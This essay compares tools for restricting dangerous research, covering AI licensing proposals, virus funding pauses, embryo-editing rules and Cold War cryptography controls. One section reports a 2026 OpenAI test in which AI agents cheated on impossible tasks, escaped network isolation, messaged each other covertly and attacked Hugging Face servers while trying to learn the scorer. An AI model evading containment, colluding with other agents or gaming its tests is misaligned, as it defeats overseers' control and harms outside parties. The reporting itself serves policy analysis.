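# Restricting dangerous AI research without banning it

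## The choices between leaving AI research alone and banning it

Governments can restrict dangerous scientific research without banning it. They can refuse to fund it, require a permit, have a committee review each project, or control who may read the results. Biologists, cryptographers and medical researchers have worked under such rules for decades. More recently, lawmakers and researchers have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Supporters fear that these models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, or could act in ways their developers cannot control. Opponents answer that the rules would slow useful work and let people who care less about safety get ahead.

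### Why a rule on release can come too late

A rule can apply at several stages of a model's life. Research is the search for new methods, and it may produce a paper but no product. Development is the building of a particular model. The developer assembles thousands of specialised chips and trains the model on large amounts of data, which gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, before or without public release. Staff may test it, write software with it, or use it to develop its successor. Release is when customers get access or anyone can download the weights.

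Many developers' safety policies concentrate on tests before release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared this with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the people who use the product. A powerful model can also harm people who never use it. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, and the model itself can pursue an unintended goal while still in training. Training is also hard to undo. Withdrawing a model ends the danger from public access, but the weights still exist and can be stolen. Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) also pointed out that a developer can satisfy every rule on release and still have the model stolen earlier from a badly secured data centre.

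In July 2026, internal use caused harm. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, running commands on computers by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. The model that drove the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

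METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed how this happened. Some agents had been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other on a server OpenAI used to distribute software packages. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. These figures are estimates. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they described these tools as often unreliable, and lacked a complete record of the agents' activity.

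The trouble had started during training. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message on the package server on 12 May and another reached the internet on 26 May, about six weeks before the attack. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, the day the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

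A law requiring safety tests before release would not have prevented any of this. The attack took place during a safety test of a model that nobody was about to release, and OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. To prevent such an incident, a rule would have to cover training and internal use, including the conditions under which developers test models. Because it would apply earlier in development, it would also burden more work that never harms anyone. METR still wanted to keep tests before release, which it considered probably necessary to stop misuse by outsiders.

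### The tools and how they differ

The table lists the main tools between leaving research alone and banning it. The first two examples are historical; the others are typical or imagined cases.

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld funding | A government declines to pay for the work, which stays legal for anyone with other money | In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
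| Withheld approval | A regulator refuses or fails to give a permission that the work needs, without a law that forbids the work | In the early 1960s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects |
| Conditional licence | A regulator permits the work as long as the holder meets stated conditions, and can suspend or revoke the permission | A company may train a frontier model only in a data centre that meets a security standard |
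| Case-by-case review | A committee judges each project before it starts | A university board reads the plan for an experiment on volunteers |
| Waiting period | A developer must let a set time pass between finishing a model and using it for a stated purpose | A company waits 30 days before it uses a new model to build the next one |
| Publication or export control | The work may go on, but the researcher needs permission to publish it or send it abroad | A programmer needs a licence to send encryption software to another country |
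| Informal request | An official asks researchers to stop or hold something back, with no legal order | An intelligence agency asks a scientist not to publish a paper |

Regulators can combine these. Smith described a chain of licences in which Microsoft would need one for its data centres and OpenAI would need two more, one to train a model there and one to offer it to customers. He also described a single licence for release, with conditions that cover how safely the company trained the model.

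The tools differ in who they cover, who must prove that the work is safe, what happens if the regulator does not respond, and what the researcher loses after a refusal.

Approval regulation places the heaviest burden of proof on the developer, who must run required tests and obtain official permission before going ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for such a system, is modelled on US aircraft certification. A company would need authorisation before starting a training run above a set size. To get it, the company would submit a timeline, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. Only a model that met every requirement could go on the market. An informal request puts the burden on the official, who has to persuade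 the researcher.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, asked what such proof would have to contain. A safety test supports a conclusion only if the testers have thought of every serious threat, the test tasks resemble the real danger closely enough, and the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and say developers currently cannot justify many of them.

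The effect of a review rule depends on what happens when the regulator doesn't respond. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA had only 60 days to object, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. If the agency did nothing in time, the company could go ahead. An agency with too few staff therefore lets nearly everything through under this kind of rule, but it would let almost nothing through if the rule required its explicit approval.

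How much a refusal hurts a scientist or company depends partly on when it comes. A scientist who loses a government grant can look for private money, and one who ignores an informal request breaks no law, though doing so may anger the agency. A company that cannot release a finished model has lost the money it spent on training, which *Certified Safe* put at more than $100 million for the most capable models of 2024. A refusal before training would spare the company that loss and reduce the pressure on the regulator to say yes.

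Coverage varies just as widely. A funding rule binds only those who take the money, and a university's board binds only the university. Many AI proposals instead use a compute threshold, which applies a rule only when training a model takes more than a set number of operations (FLOP). Such a rule covers anyone in the country who trains a large enough model but exempts smaller projects, including any that turn out to be dangerous.

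For the researcher, withheld approval can have the same effect as a ban, even though no legislature has voted to forbid the work. This can happen without any hostility from the regulator, who may not have decided what an applicant must show. According to *Certified Safe*, the unsolved problems in its own scheme include compiling a complete list of safety requirements and designing reliable experiments to show that they are met. If Barnett and Thiergart are right about the state of testing, a regulator who insisted on full justification would have to reject every application for now.

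In a fast-moving field, delay alone can have the effect of a ban. *Certified Safe* reported that the computation used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate it doubles in about 180 days, so a developer who waited that long for a regulator's answer would fall well behind competitors who did not have to wait. The one real difference from a ban is that a regulator can end the stoppage with a single decision once better evidence arrives, whereas a statutory ban lasts until the legislature changes the law. That flexibility also means that nobody has to defend the stoppage in a vote.

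### Early proposals for AI

Proposals to restrict AI research long predate current models. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) called for AI research review boards. Experts would judge whether each research proposal concerned narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Yampolskiy and Fox meant AI at roughly human level or above. Narrow work could go ahead. For the rest, Yampolskiy and Fox suggested measures "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban". They also wanted to encourage safety research, as long as its own risks stayed in proportion.

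Yampolskiy and Fox had two precedents in mind. Since the 1970s, institutional review boards have overseen university research on people with some success, though the two conceded that the boards have limited power to enforce their decisions. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists largely kept to those rules even though breaking them could have brought a competitive advantage.

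The plan's central test no longer works well, because almost any frontier model of 2026 would count as possible AGI. The boards would need a way to rank projects within that group, and Yampolskiy and Fox gave none. The idea of review boards survived in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), which proposed a similar body and cited their paper among the earlier calls for one. It modelled the body mainly on the committees that oversee laboratory biosafety, with some features from those that review research on people and animals.

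The obvious objection to review boards is that they slow down careful researchers and let someone less careful get there first. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this argument in the early 1990s. He wrote that advances in automation bring such an advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Scherer quoted Vinge in a 2016 law review article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and took the problem seriously. He observed that people could work on AI from a dormitory room, and that firms could move their projects abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive.

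The objection is stronger when less careful rivals are close behind and the rule does not reach them. Scherer himself expected large, visible companies to make the most important advances, because they had the money and because computing power might prove crucial. He was right about frontier models, and a national regulator can easily find such companies. The objection still largely applies to competition between countries and to research that needs little computing power, which can easily move out of a regulator's reach.

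In his own scheme, Scherer tried to avoid giving regulators the power to ban AI systems. His proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. To get a certificate, a company would hand over its complete source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. Uncertified systems would stay legal, but their makers would face much harsher rules in court.

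If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning a company had failed to take reasonable care. With an uncertified system, the companies would be strictly liable and have to pay even if they had been careful. Their liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could claim the whole sum from any company in the chain, from developer to operator, and leave that company to recover shares from the others. Scherer thought this would make companies pay for the harm they caused without the damage to innovation he expected from an agency with the power to ban.

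This system is mild by the four questions. A developer who does not want to prove safety can skip the certificate, and if the agency is slow or never responds, the only consequence is that the developer remains exposed to lawsuits. The system's weakness is that liability applies after the harm. It deters a company that expects to be caught and to be able to pay, but it does much less to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's assets.

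Scherer also made an exception for research, under which tests before certification would be exempt from strict liability if they took place in a closed environment. The agency might, for example, bar tests on networked computers or on systems above a certain level of computing power. The OpenAI evaluation of July 2026 would probably have broken a ban on networked computers, since its agents shared a server that was connected to the internet. It is less clear whether strict liability would then have applied, because Scherer confined it in one place to uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use" and in another extended it to companies that merely develop them.

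A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would class development and training, as well as release, as abnormally dangerous activities. It would also rule out the defence that the AI system acted autonomously.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, brought licensing into US politics in September 2023 with a short framework for an AI law. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The framework also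 included liability in court and export controls on advanced models and hardware, so it combined several of the tools in the table.

It set no deadline for the oversight body and no standard for refusing a licence, and it did not specify whether a company would need the licence before training or only before release. The two senators' bill of September 2025, described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), was more definite. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme, and those who deployed a model without doing so would pay $1 million for every day it ran. Because that penalty applies to deployment, it would give a company little reason to change how it trains models or uses them internally.

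## Pathogen and embryo research: paused funding and withheld approval

Two of these tools have a long record in biology. Since 2014 the US government has several times withheld money from experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Since the end of 2015 Congress has kept the FDA from considering any request to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. Congress did not pass a law against the research in either case.

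### The 2014 funding pause

In gain-of-function research, scientists change a virus or other microbe to give it a new ability. Much of this work carries little risk. The dispute is over experiments that might make a virus spread more easily between people or cause worse disease. Supporters want to learn which changes to watch for in nature, so that vaccines can be ready. Opponents fear that an infected laboratory worker could carry the altered virus outside and start a pandemic.

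The dispute became public in 2011 and 2012, over two studies of H5N1 bird flu supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that federal advisers first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed, then voted to publish them in full. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that such results were worth the danger. He pointed to a mutation that had crippled a flu virus in the laboratory but later helped a related strain spread around the world. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, one of the scientists behind the studies, replied that the work had already shown why countries should stockpile vaccine.

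In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox virus were found in an unsecured NIH storage room, and another federal laboratory shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. These accidents led the White House to pause new federal funding on 17 October for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread through the air.

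The pause applied unevenly to existing work. The U.S. government (2014) told researchers that it had stopped affected work done under contract, but that scientists with grants were pausing voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Computer modelling and most testing of natural viruses continued, and the pause did not cover privately funded experiments.

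NIH first identified 18 projects that the funding pause might affect. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quotes Francis Collins, then NIH's director, as saying that the final count was 21 and that 10 of those projects had received money through exemptions. The government had planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months.

If almost half the projects could pass a test of urgent necessity, either officials applied the test generously or the pause had covered too many projects. Virologists who spoke to Undark said the pause was too broad. Officials held up some influenza projects that they later judged low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, though he wasn't proposing to create a new virus. Other researchers changed their plans without being ordered to. Seema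 Lakdawala cut back her work on dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. Two years later, campus police confiscated a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses from her, and the FBI called her. By her account, the university eventually accepted that the viruses were harmless.

The pause also affected at least one laboratory abroad that received American funding. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had bird flu projects that were approved before the pause and then put on hold.

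It is impossible to measure whether any of this made the public safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents, so nobody can work out how often an altered virus might escape. The pause also poorly matched the accidents that led to it, since it did not cover anthrax or smallpox.

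### Review of single projects, 2017 to 2024

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), its parent department, began reviewing risky projects one by one. The scheme had the cumbersome name Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. It worked like this:

1. Outside scientists judged the grant application on its merits, as they would any other.
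2. The funding agency decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen that someone had enhanced and that could cause a pandemic. Viruses found in nature did not count, however dangerous they were.
3. If the answer was yes, the agency sent the proposal to an HHS committee, together with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for limiting the risks. HHS did not name the committee's members.
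4. The committee asked whether the science was sound, whether the pathogen could plausibly start a pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well.
5. The committee advised the agency to fund the work, to fund it with changes or to refuse. The agency wrote any changes into the terms of the grant.

Researchers who wanted federal money thus needed conditional approval under P3CO, but a company or foundation that paid for its own experiments did not.

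The committee reviewed only four projects. *Research Reviews*, the official record kept by ASPR, the HHS office for health emergencies, shows that two of them had won funding in 2013, but NIH redirected the money to safer work during the 2014 pause. The committee accepted both projects with changes, and the money became available for them again in 2019. The committee refused the risky parts of the other two projects. One, referred in 2019, went ahead without those parts, and the other, referred in 2024, received no funding.

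Four cases could mean that very little such research exists. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had advised the government on the bird flu papers, told Undark that only a handful of US laboratories do it. But agencies may also have failed to refer projects. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that people could interpret "reasonably anticipated" in different ways. HHS therefore could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, according to *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

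The best-known dispute over which experiments the restrictions covered concerns an NIH-funded coronavirus study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO applied. Defenders of that decision argue that the altered virus was no better at infecting human cells than the original, while critics think both rules should have applied. HHS never published how many projects applicants withdrew after agencies referred them for review, so outsiders cannot tell how many scientists gave up.

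One scientist who did not give up described the process anonymously to Undark. Their team applied to NIH in February 2022 to study why certain mutations helped the Covid-19 virus spread. Reviewers liked the proposal but said it needed P3CO review. The team objected that it was using a weakened form of the original virus, which could not compete with the strains already circulating, but NIH overruled it. With no template to follow, the team spent hundreds of hours guessing what the committee wanted and submitted its paperwork in January 2024. In July the committee refused, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

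By elimination, this must be the project that ASPR lists as referred in 2024. The official record therefore makes it look as if the decision came within the year, but the applicant had waited 29 months. Most of the delay came before the formal review, so a deadline for the committee would not have prevented it.

Some of P3CO's critics wanted it to be stricter. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the benefits only had to justify the risks, not explicitly outweigh them. Lipsitch saw a loophole in the question about safer methods. Some scientific questions, such as whether a particular natural strain could evolve to spread between people, can only be answered by a dangerous experiment, so the most dangerous projects could pass that test most easily. He still called P3CO "a small step forward" because it at least created a formal procedure. Samuel Stanley,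 who chaired the government's biosecurity advisers, argued that the experiments should continue because dangerous strains will evolve anyway and scientists need to stay ahead of them.

### From review to a ban on funding

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a replacement for P3CO that combined it with older rules on research that could be misused for weapons. The new policy sorted projects into two categories. Category 1 covered work with a longer list of dangerous agents and needed oversight by the university and the funding agency. Category 2 covered enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic and could also need review by the agency's parent department. The policy would require special review for more experiments than before, though fewer than a draft proposed the previous year. Like P3CO, it covered only federally funded work.

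It was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and ordered a new policy. NIH gave grant holders 13 days to report any such work it hadn't already found, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported 40 suspended projects in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

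The order also asked for a strategy, due within 180 days, on research without federal funding. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* pointed out that the deadline had passed on 1 November 2025 and urged Congress to write the policy into law.

The U.S. government issued its new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. Under P3CO, the government could fund a dangerous experiment if the safeguards and benefits were good enough, but the new policy rules that out. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of reaching it, if significant harm to society could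 result. The ban covers any microbe or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

A single independent body reviews work that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome to confirm that it falls outside the ban, and should answer within 90 days where practicable. Scientists must assess their own proposals and sign a statement of the result, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no problem. If an approved project unexpectedly seems to fall under the ban, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

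The ban still doesn't cover privately funded research, and according to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute. But a university that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function work on its premises that others fund, and report it every year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and warned that not doing so may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. This leaves a large gap, because private laboratories do an estimated quarter of US research on human pathogens.

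The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safe laboratories and training instead. The policy partly addresses the objection by stating that it does not prohibit essential medical products or defences against biological weapons, and by allowing faster review in emergencies. Neither provision helps a scientist who cannot tell which category a project falls into. Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter control for more than a decade, said the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

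His uncertainty is reasonable, because whether a project is banned or merely reviewed depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and something that "could potentially" happen. Funding agencies were supposed to publish detailed guidance within 120 days, by mid-November. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed NIH's requirements as pending and the suspended projects as paused. By then, some scientists on those projects had waited about a year and a half for rules that would let them apply to resume.

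### The budget clause on edited embryos

Congress has used its power over money differently for human embryos. Biologists call changing an embryo's genes heritable editing because the resulting person can pass the changes on to their own children. Anyone in the United States who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo needs the FDA's permission for a clinical trial, whoever is paying. Normally the sponsor of a trial files an application and may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects. The drug law of 1938 also treated the agency's silence as consent.

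In December 2015 Congress blocked that route with a clause in the law that funds the FDA. The agency may not spend money even to acknowledge an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The clause also treats any such application as never received, so the 30 days never start, however good the company's safety data is.

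The clause lasts only as long as the budget it belongs to, so Congress must keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks. The clause does not apply to laboratory work that stops short of pregnancy. A separate budget clause from 1996 bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, but scientists with private money may edit them where state law allows. A team at Oregon Health & Science University published such work in 2017.

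The law professor Glenn Cohen and the physician Eli Adashi objected in *Science* in 2016 that the clause also blocked mitochondrial replacement. This treatment uses a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on certain severe diseases, and its effects can be inherited. Britain legalised it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born after the treatment. Because the clause kept the FDA from weighing the evidence for a comparable American trial, families in the United States could not join one at home.

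The case for withholding approval from embryo editing rests on safety. In 2020 an international commission convened by the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. That is a good reason for the FDA to refuse an application today, but a weaker reason for forbidding the agency to review one, because a developer then has no way to learn what evidence would be enough.

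### Project licences in the United Kingdom

Under a British law passed in 1990, research on human embryos requires a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, whether the funding is public or private. The authority licenses each project separately, for up to three years. Applicants must show that the work serves a purpose named in the law, such as understanding infertility or serious disease, and that it requires human embryos. They may not keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days. Research without a licence is a crime.

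The biologist Kathy Niakan, of the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied in September 2015 to edit donated embryos and study their first week of development. The authority announced its approval on 1 February 2016, on condition that an ethics committee also agreed. Her team published its main result, on a gene that early embryos need to develop, in September 2017. The project took about two years from application to publication, which is less time than it took for the American Covid-19 proposal to be refused.

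The two regulators were judging different dangers, since research on embryos in a dish cannot start a pandemic. But the British authority also had a specific list of conditions to check and the power to approve research. It cannot license a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which Parliament prohibited with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

### He Jiankui

The most serious known breach happened in China, where He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but carried no serious penalty. His paperwork included an ethics approval from a Shenzhen hospital, but the hospital denied that its committee had ever met to discuss the project and said it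 suspected that the signatures were forged.

A journalist, not a regulator, uncovered the experiment. On 25 November 2018 Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that he had found the study in a Chinese register of clinical trials, where He Jiankui's team had entered it only that month. He Jiankui then announced that twin girls had already been born. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy. Some had urged him not to go ahead, but none had made what they knew public.

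The university dismissed him in January 2019. A third edited child had been born by December, when a Shenzhen court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Chinese authorities also barred the three men for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for public research money. In 2021 China amended its criminal code to make implanting an edited embryo an explicit crime.

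Scientists who examined He's data criticised the work as well as the secrecy. The edits did not match the natural mutation he had meant to copy, and they appeared to differ from cell to cell, so nobody could be confident that the girls were protected or unharmed. An honest review would probably have stopped the project for those reasons alone. But a review board sees only what researchers submit, and the hospitals and clinics involved had no routine way to check that an approval was genuine.

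After his punishment, scientists still disagreed about what the rule should be. In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for countries to stop all clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, was among those who preferred to work out strict standards for eventual use. Daley thought a moratorium would leave open who should end it and on what evidence.

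### Companies that look abroad

Since 2025 several start-ups have openly set out to create gene-edited babies, as He did in secret. Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the biochemist Lucas Harrington, announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that the company had been looking at countries where it might be allowed to work, including the United Arab Emirates. Harrington said the company was in no rush and would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed that editing was safe. Press reports named Honduras as a possible site for the first trials by Bootstrap Bio, another Californian start-up.

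These plans suggest that the FDA clause works in the United States, since the companies do not plan to defy it there. They also show that refusing to consider any evidence can push a company towards places with less experience of judging it. In May 2025 three scientific and industry groups for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The moratorium would stop a trial in the Emirates or Honduras only if the governments there agreed to enforce it.

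## Cryptography research: requests to pause, prepublication review and export licences

The rules for pathogens and embryos control experiments, but in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, US officials have concentrated on publication. This is because the research often needs only a computer, and governments usually worry that someone will read the results. In the 1970s officials used patent law to silence inventors, in the 1980s they asked to see papers before publication, and in the 1990s they required programmers to get a licence before putting encryption software online. In December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had gone further and asked two AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

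The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s it had the country's most advanced cryptography largely to itself. Then businesses began to send sensitive data between computers, and university researchers began to study the subject. Corrigan-Gibbs writes in *Keeping Secrets* that the agency feared public knowledge of cryptography would severely hamper its intelligence work.

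### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods. Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his students were to present work related to public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key in private. Before the meeting, IEEE member Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the society that the talks could expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. US law treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, and a talk that foreigners could attend might count as an export.

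According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer promised to defend Hellman in court but warned that the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the speakers would have their universities' legal backing. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

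In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, one of its computer scientists, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If he explained its principles to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and did not tell him whether he could appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled voice calls. Both orders drew protests and press coverage. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

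According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Patent Office could raise doubts but had to issue such an order if the head of a defence agency believed that publishing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security". Defence agencies had asked for more than 41,000 orders over 40 years through their main patent board, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

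Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order against Davida a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it although the material had already appeared in print. But Inman had approved the Nicolai order himself, after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when unsure. He then required a board of senior staff to agree to any new request. The committee welcomed this change but did not accept the excuse of a bureaucratic error, since the law made the head of the agency responsible.

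The secrecy law also had a gap, because it applied only to people who sought a patent. Inman acknowledged that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal instead.

### The dispute over research grants

In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had looked into a similar claim two years earlier and found no law to support it. The NSF agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for comment, but its programme officer would not accept secret, unexplained advice to reject a proposal.

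This arrangement broke down in August 1980. The NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused because he worried the NSA might try to classify his results and cut off his funding if he resisted.

The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he report any result that might need to be classified, then delay publication for up to 60 days while the government decided whether to classify it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to this wording when Ronald Rivest, an MIT researcher and another inventor of RSA, applied for a grant. MIT negotiated a version that both sides accepted, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund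 cryptography.

The NSA's objections delayed the two cryptography grants but did not stop them, because a second agency was willing to fund the work and a university was willing to argue over the terms. By contrast, the 2014 pause on virus experiments was a single decision that covered every federal funder.

### Voluntary review before publication

Inman wanted a more orderly system than secrecy orders. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that American scholars might rediscover and publish the methods the NSA used to read foreign messages, which would lead foreign governments to improve their codes. Scholars might also publish principles that protected American equipment. Inman thought the government had too little power to prevent this, since he knew of no limit on publishing private cryptography research inside the United States. He said any new restriction should cover only a small core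 of critical information. He also said the government should have to prove its case, a court should review it, and anyone who lost money as a result should receive compensation.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group first considered a compulsory system, under which everyone would have to send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. It rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme, which they designed as follows:

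1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and chose the research areas it wanted to see.
2. It invited authors in those areas to send their manuscripts to the agency at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
3. It returned each manuscript promptly. If it wanted a change, a deletion or a delay, it explained why as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appointed two of them and the president's science adviser appointed the other three.
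5. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the result.

Wallerstein reported that about 46 papers had gone through the process by 1982. The NSA thought two of them raised national security problems, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Researchers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year on cryptography at the time, so the agency was seeing a substantial share of them.

Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against the plan. In a minority report he argued against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had similarly told Congress in March 1980 that, with the new microprocessors, a programmer could turn an abstract procedure into a working encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would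 use the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

The House committee complained that the group's public members had "accepted on faith" that open research threatened national security. The members had not received a 1978 Justice Department opinion that questioned whether export rules could constitutionally restrict cryptographic ideas. The NSA's lawyers disagreed with that opinion, and the government had kept it private for nearly two years.

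The NSA was not fully satisfied either. Authors sent their papers to the agency and to a journal at the same time, so a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough could be published before anyone noticed the danger. The agency expected that risk to grow as more people entered the field.

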